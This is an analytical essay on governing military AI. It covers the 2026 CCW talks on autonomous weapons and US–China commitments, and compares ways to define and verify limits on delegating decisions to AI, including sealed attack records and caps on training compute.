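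*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the elements in detail. States should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command, set suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, scale and area of an operation, and make it possible to stop the weapons where feasible. They cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, complained that the experts had restated general principles without agreeing on any new prohibition. A ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but did not reach the final text.

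In November the members met in Geneva for a review conference to decide what to do with the elements. 日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the result:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states led by no major military power | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Draft by the Peruvian committee chair | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
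| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided nature | 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted to settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating a binding protocol, because they thought another round of discussion would only repeat the last one. Jurist reports that most governments at the conference considered the existing laws of war inadequate for automated targeting.

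The United States had told the United Nations in 2024 that the experts were working toward an instrument, so it did not object to writing one, but it wanted the instrument to be voluntary. In a working paper before the conference, it argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them well.

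Russia held that existing law already covered autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, attributes the collapse of an all-night session to Russian objections. Jurist also blames American opposition. The final document records that the members failed to agree even on an agenda, but it does not name the objectors.

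China's position is less clear. In 2018 it called for a short protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. In October 2026 it abstained on a UN committee resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument." The resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea against.

That vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution asked for an "instrument" without requiring it to be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted fewer supporters during the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, puts the campaign's count of all supporters worldwide at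 130.

The members compromised by telling the experts to "elaborate" an instrument, not to negotiate a protocol, and to recommend later whether it should be binding. Each side could therefore accept the mandate without giving up the outcome it wanted. The experts must reach that recommendation by consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028.

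### How the commitments rate

The ratings below use the three dimensions of legalization and are necessarily rough.

| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Third-party delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Low: joint political statement | Moderate: one kind of decision, but "human control" has no definition | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Low: announced in a fact sheet | Low: no agreed list of incidents | None |
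| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Very low: an oral account by one side | Low: three versions | None |
| CCW elements, September 2026 | Low: non-binding | Low: limits without numbers | None |
| CCW mandate, November 2026 | Low: a decision about procedure | High on the timetable, none on conduct | Very low: the experts represent their own governments |

Most of these commitments would fall in the last row of Abbott and colleagues' table of eight combinations, alongside spheres of influence and the balance of power. The CCW members could be precise when they chose to be. They set the dates of the experts' two sessions in 2027 and estimated that ten days of meetings would cost $348,700.

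States generally accept that the laws of war, which are binding, apply to autonomous weapons, so an army may not use a drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. But those laws mainly govern whom an army may attack and with what precautions, and they contain no express rule on how much of the work it may leave to software. None of the commitments in the table limits what private firms may hand over to AI, except Xi's general remark that AI should stay under human control, which neither government has turned into a rule.

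### One drone, several official readings

National policies fill some of the gaps, but each uses its own terms. Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to search an area ten kilometers square for six hours and destroy mobile rocket launchers. The drones recognize launchers and attack them without asking anyone. An operator can recall the drones unless the enemy jams the radio, and their software does not learn during the flight.

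Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The United States explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. The policy does not require a human to control the weapon by hand. The commander chose the kind of target, the area and the time, so the drones would probably meet this standard. Pentagon officials could still reject them for unreliable software, since the policy also requires testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials.

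China set out its criteria in a 2022 working paper, which would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It gave them five basic characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention or control throughout the whole task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of the circumstances and the target.
- They learn on their own and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

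The drones are lethal, but they do not clearly have any of the other four characteristics. If the enemy jammed the radio, nobody could stop the drones, and China might also argue that they were operating without human control. The paper does not make clear whether one or two characteristics are enough for a ban. If a weapon must have all five, the ban covers almost nothing that an army would want, because a weapon that attacks anyone and cannot be stopped endangers its owner as much as the enemy.

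Under the CCW elements, the drones count as lethal autonomous weapons because nobody chose a particular launcher or the moment to attack it. Using them would probably be acceptable, since the commander limited the target, duration and area. It is unclear from the elements whether the commander could have sent two hundred drones for six days.

The ICRC asks for "meaningful human control," a phrase it repeats in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. It would therefore want these drones restricted, but perhaps not banned. If the army changed the software to look for soldiers instead of launchers, the ICRC would want them banned. The American and Chinese criteria would give no obvious reason for a ban, because soldiers are lawful targets and the drones would still be selective.

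So for the original drone, the official wordings differ much more than the results. The United States and China are more likely to quarrel over other designs, with each applying its own published policy. An American commander might carefully choose an area of sea and then launch an underwater drone that cannot receive a recall signal. American officials could say that the commander had used appropriate judgment, while China could object that nobody could stop the weapon. If a Chinese officer launched a drone that could be reliably switched off, but had little idea what it would attack, China could defend the launch because the drone could be stopped, while American officials could object that the officer had not used appropriate judgment.

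The experts still had not settled on one phrase late in their work. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* mentions a delegation at the January 2026 talks that wanted to prohibit any weapon that did not allow either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgement and control." "Meaningful," "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" are all standards, and no court is responsible for applying them.

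### First steps or business as usual?

Supporters of the CCW compromise can point to the states it keeps involved. A protocol binds only the countries that ratify it, and even the uncontroversial one on blinding lasers had 111 parties out of 128 CCW members in May 2026. If the United States, Russia and China refused to join a protocol on autonomous weapons, it would not bind many of the armies most able to build them. 日本時事新聞 argues that Japan could end up bound while its neighbors were not.

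The United States argued for guidelines before the conference. Breaking Defense (2023) describes a fear in Washington that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in countries that obeyed it and would not cover dangerous software outside weapons. The United States instead offered non-binding principles for all military uses of AI.

Work on the CCW texts has also moved from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward." Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the earlier draft elements and warned that anything weaker would undo the progress made in twelve years of discussion. The ozone negotiators similarly moved from a general convention to exact limits.

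But the ozone negotiators needed only two and a half years. The CCW experts will report in 2028 at the earliest, and members would then still have to adopt a protocol and ratify it. Meanwhile, armies can build and deploy weapons that their governments will then want the protocol to permit, as the Soviet Union did with the SS-19. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Stop Killer Robots warned before the conference that a mandate with no specified outcome would be "a meaningless waste of resources." Løvold adds that the CCW adopted its last protocol in 2003 and that consensus gives determined opponents a veto in practice.

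None of the commitments is known to have made a government cancel or change a weapon. Bessent seems to have expected little disruption. In the same interview he said that American AI companies must keep their lead over China, and that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition."

The case for first steps is therefore stronger for the CCW than for the US–China commitments. The CCW members have an agreed text to build on, even if it requires little of them. Between 2024 and 2026, the United States and China went from a narrow promise that both had published to a broad one that only an American official has described. The incident channel may reduce misunderstandings, but it does not clarify the broad promise. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text from that meeting could show which of Bessent's three versions,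 if any, China accepts.

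## How precise could a limit on AI delegation be, and could a rival check it?

If Trump and Xi wanted a joint text on military AI, their lawyers would first have to decide what to count. Decisions are harder to count than missile launchers because they have no natural unit. Suppose software examines images of 1,000 buildings, discards 900, ranks the rest and recommends striking the top ten. An officer approves eight. An army could honestly report that the software made no decisions if only the final approval counts, ten if each recommendation counts, or 1,000 if sorting a building counts.

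Software limits are also hard for outsiders to check. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) points out that an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely controlled one and differ only in a single software setting. Inspecting the software would not help much. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) expects armed forces to reject such inspections as too intrusive, and notes that the owner could load a different version soon after the inspectors left.

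A human can also approve an action without judging it. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) describes targeting software that did not register that a building had been a working school for over a decade. The people involved deferred to the software, so in effect they did not know the building was a school.

Finally, the same system can do civilian and military work. A model that summarizes insurance claims can summarize intercepted messages on the same chips later the same day. In this respect, AI resembles the anti-satellite weapons that the superpowers failed to limit.

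### One limit drafted three ways

Two rivals might write a limit on military AI delegation in any of the following ways. These drafts are invented, though the second follows one of Bessent's descriptions of the Trump–Xi understanding.

- **Meaningful control:** "Each party shall maintain meaningful human control over its weapons."
- **Human involved:** "No party shall launch a major military operation without a human being involved."
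- **Nuclear release:** "No party shall release a nuclear weapon unless two officials named in the annex have approved the release and an officer has authenticated their approval. Each party shall keep a record of every approval."

| | Meaningful control | Human involved | Nuclear release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What conduct does it define?** | None exactly, since "meaningful" is a matter of degree | Launching a "major" operation with no human at all | Releasing a nuclear weapon without the listed approvals |
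| **What would show a breach?** | Nothing conclusive | Proof that nobody ordered the operation | A release with no valid approval on record |
| **What secrets would checking expose?** | Possibly everything about how a force makes decisions | Very little | Who can order a launch, and how officers recognize a genuine order |
| **How could a state comply in form only?** | By calling its existing procedures meaningful | By having a general sign one order for a whole campaign | By having officials approve whatever software recommends |
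| **How does it age?** | It covers new weapons, but states disagree about how | It weakens as operations become continuous | It stays clear but misses new dangers |

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that governments do not share a definition of "meaningful human control" or of "human in the loop." In December 2024, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" and several similar phrases into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The vagueness also makes inspection more intrusive, because a suspicious government can always ask to see more if no particular fact can settle whether control was meaningful.

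The "human involved" draft needs little inspection because almost nothing would breach it. It is also unclear whether the draft covers cyberattacks. AsiaOne reports that Bessent, in the interview where he described the understanding, also complained of "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks, but he did not say whether a cyberattack could be a major military operation.

The nuclear draft is the clearest, and its central idea, human control over nuclear weapons, should be fairly easy to accept. All five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have endorsed it in some form, as have India and Pakistan. A US law for fiscal year 2025 makes it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. That phrase would be easier to turn into a checklist than "human control".

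But the records would be of little use for nuclear weapons. There are no releases to record in peacetime, and nobody is likely to check the records after a nuclear attack. A rival could check only the procedure, perhaps by watching an exercise, and the host could change the procedure the next day. A list of the officials who can approve a launch would also help an enemy that wanted to kill them first.

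The two sides could partly protect the names with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file into a short code. Anyone who later receives the file can repeat the calculation and see whether the code matches, but nobody can work backward from the code to the file. Each government could give its rival the code for its list and keep the list. It would have to add a long random number to the list before computing the code, because otherwise the rival could compute the codes for likely combinations of officials until one matched.

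Hash codes cannot show whether an official thought about the decision. A president with eight minutes to respond to a warning might approve the software's recommendation in ten seconds, and the record would still show two valid approvals.

### A cap on the risk of an accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) suggest that instead of requiring a human in the loop, nuclear states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, 1 in 10,000,000 per year, whatever mixture of people and software they use. The idea comes from American regulators of nuclear power, who in 1986 set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

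Engineers estimate such risks with event trees, which follow an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warning software reports nonexistent missiles once a century. Backup sensors fail to correct the error one time in 1,000, and so do the human operators. The yearly risk from this fault is then

0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000,000,

which is a tenth of the cap. If the operators come to trust the software and miss half the errors, the risk rises to 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 200,000, which is 50 times the cap. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, so this method captures the problem of empty approval better than any of the three drafts does.

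The number is exact, but a rival could not check it. The calculation depends on details of warning and command systems that no nuclear state would reveal, and Saltini and Pan concede that these methods are weak at estimating human and organizational failures. The historical record is also too short to confirm a low risk, since eighty years without an accidental launch would be statistically compatible with a risk as high as 3.7 percent a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Saltini and Pan think the exercise would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would show governments how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is a good reason for each government to do the calculation for itself, though it does not give a rival grounds to trust the result.

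### Checking attacks after they happen

Records are more useful for conventional attacks, which armies carry out often. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) looked for ways to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, and Altmann has since set out their method in more detail. A treaty would require a responsible human to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, with an exception for close-in defenses such as the automatic guns on ships. Each attack would leave a trail:

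1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Software computes a hash code for each record and adds the time. The control station sends its code to the weapon straight after the attack, which helps to show that the two were in contact.
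3. An international organization regularly collects the codes, while the army keeps the records.
4. Months later, the organization asks for the records of some attacks, chosen at random or after a complaint, and checks that they match the codes.

The delay protects military secrets while they matter, and the codes stop an army from rewriting its records in the meantime. The organization could examine a random sample instead of every attack. If 2 percent of 10,000 recorded attacks lacked an operator, a random sample of 150 would include at least one such attack about 95 percent of the time.

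A cheating army would probably leave its autonomous attacks out of the records. Investigators would then need other evidence, and Kallenborn suggests several kinds. Drones that react faster than any human could, or that adapt to events in numbers too large for operators to direct each one, would suggest autonomy. A recovered drone with no means of receiving commands would be strong evidence of autonomy, and one without a specialized AI chip would be strong evidence against it. But an army can encrypt a drone's data or make the drone destroy itself, and a swarm on a preset GPS route may look autonomous when it is not.

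The records could also reveal hasty approval. If one operator approved 60 attacks in an hour, the operator spent an average of one minute on each. Negotiators could set a minimum review time, such as 30 seconds, but armies might then program their systems to wait exactly 30 seconds, much as navies built cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons, the treaty limit. The wait would not ensure that the operator used the time to review the attack.

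Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study systematically how a state could cheat, and that weapons that destroy themselves in an attack would need different rules. The method also does not suit a weapon that must operate without contact, such as an underwater drone. An army that wants autonomous weapons because they could keep working if an enemy jammed its radios would give up that advantage by accepting the limit.

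### Limits on ministries and firms

Governments might also want to limit AI delegation in civilian life. A government might fear that a rival's companies will gain an advantage by handing over more decisions to AI than domestic companies are allowed to, or that a fault in an automated bank or power grid will spread across the border.

Vague limits on AI delegation would work no better. A bank could claim meaningful control over its lending because managers set the software's targets, and a minister could be "involved" in every major decision by signing a long list once a month. A specific rule would be clearer. It could bar a grid operator from cutting off a city's electricity without a named official's approval, and a blackout would be hard to hide. But grids sometimes have to cut off customers within seconds to prevent a wider failure, so the rule would need an emergency exception, which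 an operator could abuse.

Checking would be harder than in the military case because a large economy has millions of firms, and their records contain trade secrets and customers' private details. A rival would mostly have to trust the other state's regulators. Reporters, courts and disgruntled employees would expose some breaches, but more in an open society than in a closed one, so the more open state would give its rival better evidence than it received.

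A cap on the share of decisions made by AI seems to avoid these arguments about wording. Suppose a treaty lets each ministry leave at most half of its decisions to AI. A welfare ministry handles 100,000 claims a year. Software alone approves 60,000 claims of $500 each. It recommends refusing 30,000 claims of $1,000 each, and an official confirms each refusal with a click. Officials decide the remaining 10,000 claims, worth $9,000 each, without the software.

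| Counting rule | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Claims that software settled alone | 60% |
| Claims that software settled or gave a recommendation on | 90% |
| Software's share after the ministry also counts 100,000 routine human decisions, such as which letter to send | 30% |
| Share of the money claimed, for claims that software settled alone | 20% |

The ministry does the same thing in every row, but it breaches the cap under the first two counting rules and complies under the others.

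New START's counting rule for bombers was also inaccurate, but both sides could see the bombers, and neither could change the count without adding or removing an aircraft. A ministry can easily lower the share of decisions made by AI by creating more decisions for people to make. A cap on that share also treats every decision alike, so a government could comply by giving people trivial choices while software made the important ones.

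### Limiting computing power instead

In SALT I the superpowers limited silos because they could not see warheads. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a silo is computing power, since training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it is safe to do so. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

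| Activity | Limit in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Any training run above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Chips outside monitored sites | No cluster more powerful than 16 H100s |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so at full speed they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and roughly two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit on clusters therefore does much more to prevent banned large training runs than to prevent unreported medium-sized ones.

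Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But that cap still led to a dispute over compliance, because seismologists could only estimate the size of a distant explosion. During the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the cap. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure tests.

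The right cap on training compute is also uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four set a cap on training, ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft to 10²⁷. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so only the MIRI draft's cap would have banned it.

Small sites would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centers with the power of about 10,000 H100s, because these need large and distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. The MIRI limit is 16, less than 1/600 of the number that satellites can reliably detect. Inspectors cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

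Researchers have used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. They think governments could track new chips more easily, because very few factories can make them. They caution that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

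A fixed cap also becomes weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of what it was. At that rate, after four years a run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what now takes 10²⁴. Their draft therefore restricts research as well, and lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) would also let an international agency lower the limit as methods improve.

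None of these caps limits AI delegation. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, and it allows exemptions for self-driving cars, which hand nearly every driving decision to a machine. Running a trained model takes little computing compared with training it. At about two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) for each decision would use 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per decision. Sixteen H100s working at a tenth of full speed could make about 680,000 such decisions a day, without any training and without exceeding the limit on unmonitored clusters.

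An army could obey every limit on training and still let an existing model choose all its targets. These limits might slow AI delegation indirectly, because governments are less tempted to rely on weaker models. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling how people use trained models would require more invasive measures than their draft contains.

### Six ways to check how a state uses its chips

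*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers how to check the use of models as well as their training. It draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six largely independent layers of verification. Each layer could in principle establish compliance by itself, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
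|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep logs of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate total computing from signs such as power use, and inspectors rerun some declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
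| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted signals reveal violations | Hard for third parties to confirm |

The last three layers could begin with little preparation. Engineers still have to build or test much of the equipment for the first three, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around those layers until research makes substantial progress.

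The layers cover only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. They think chip features and network taps might also detect smaller uses, though small ones could hide within the sensors' margin of error. They also note that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military tasks. The computer inside a drone is far below their threshold.

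Even perfect verification of this kind would show only which model ran, on what data and with what output. It could confirm that a model recommended ten targets, but not whether an officer weighed those recommendations or just accepted them. Inspectors would need records from the command post, rather than the data center, to learn that.

Data center inspections also face the transparency-security trade-off. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Checking these declarations might show each side how quickly the other can mobilize its computing power and which sites support military work. The host might therefore release less data, which would leave the other side less certain and lead it to demand more access. Like Vaynman, Daley wants hosts to be able to verify what inspectors collect, but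 considers it unproven that this could work against a determined state.

### Exact limits now, or principles first?

The main argument for writing exact limits soon is that armies may otherwise build the weapons first, as happened with the SS-19. Altmann argued in 2024 that it was already too late to ban armed drones, which some 40 countries owned. He thought states could still ban weapons that search an area and choose their own targets, because armies did not yet depend on them, but he expected this to become impossible within a few years. Vague promises can also make governments complacent. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that an American-led declaration on military AI used words such as "responsible," "appropriate" and "auditable" but left each state to decide what they meant.

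Supporters of starting with principles can reply that the two sides are not ready to define the terms. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the United States worked for a couple of years to get China to accept a single sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. If one sentence took that long, an annex of definitions could take much longer. Technical cooperation can help prepare for negotiations. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later used for the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley cites this example but thinks AI is changing too fast for such a slow process, and recommends short cycles of joint testing.

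States have also accepted many limits that nobody oversees. The Alva Myrdal Centre analyzed 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons the treaties regulate are subject to no oversight. This shows that governments will agree to limits without oversight, but it does not show whether they comply with them.

Lin doubts that either approach could restrain a rival. Lin argues that satellites cannot show what software does and a determined government can disguise its code, so any limit on military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable." Instead, Lin recommends that each state reduce the dangers in its own nuclear systems, for example by using AI where people have time to review its output. The argument is strong for nuclear command, where nobody will hand over the evidence. But it goes too far when applied to "any military purpose," because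 Altmann's sealed records and Kallenborn's wreckage could provide some evidence about conventional attacks.

Deciding how much evidence is enough is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty the two governments signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Negotiators on AI could similarly start with the decisions that need the least inspection.

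The argument for exact limits is strongest for nuclear release, because the main governments already accept the principle of human control but have not defined it. The Arms Control Association reported that, as of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to put human control of nuclear weapons into practice. Principles and joint testing make more sense for target selection, where governments disagree about the aim as well as the wording.

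### A short list, a general clause and scheduled revision

Negotiators could combine the two approaches by listing a few acts that always need human approval, adding a general clause for everything else, and fixing dates for revising the list. ICRAC, a committee of researchers who campaign for robot arms control, favors a similar combination in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*: simple principles, clear definitions, stated exceptions, declarations of existing autonomous weapons, and an organization that validates records.

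Canfil's findings suggest that the general clause should name a kind of thing and avoid words of degree. A clause such as "No uncrewed weapon may attack a target that a human operator has not selected" is broad, but it leaves less to argue about than "meaningful control." It resembles the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop," which requires an operator to select and authorize specific targets. Governments could still disagree about whether an operator who accepts a list of ten targets has selected each one. The text should also state that the list of acts does not narrow the general clause, to avoid another dispute like the one over lasers and the ABM Treaty.

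The two sides might meet every two years to consider adding items to the list, such as cyberattacks on power grids. The existing list should stay in force if they cannot agree, so that neither side can end the limits by refusing to negotiate. The side that leads in a technology will probably still block any item that covers that technology.

The hardest part may be choosing the first items. Rivals would accept a rule on nuclear release most readily, but they could hardly check it, and could check a rule on drone attacks much better. The United States and Russia, however, have opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Altmann suggests a smaller step: armies would voluntarily keep sealed records of drone attacks before any treaty exists. A trusted intermediary would hold the records' hash codes, so that an army accused of using autonomous weapons could prove its records were authentic.
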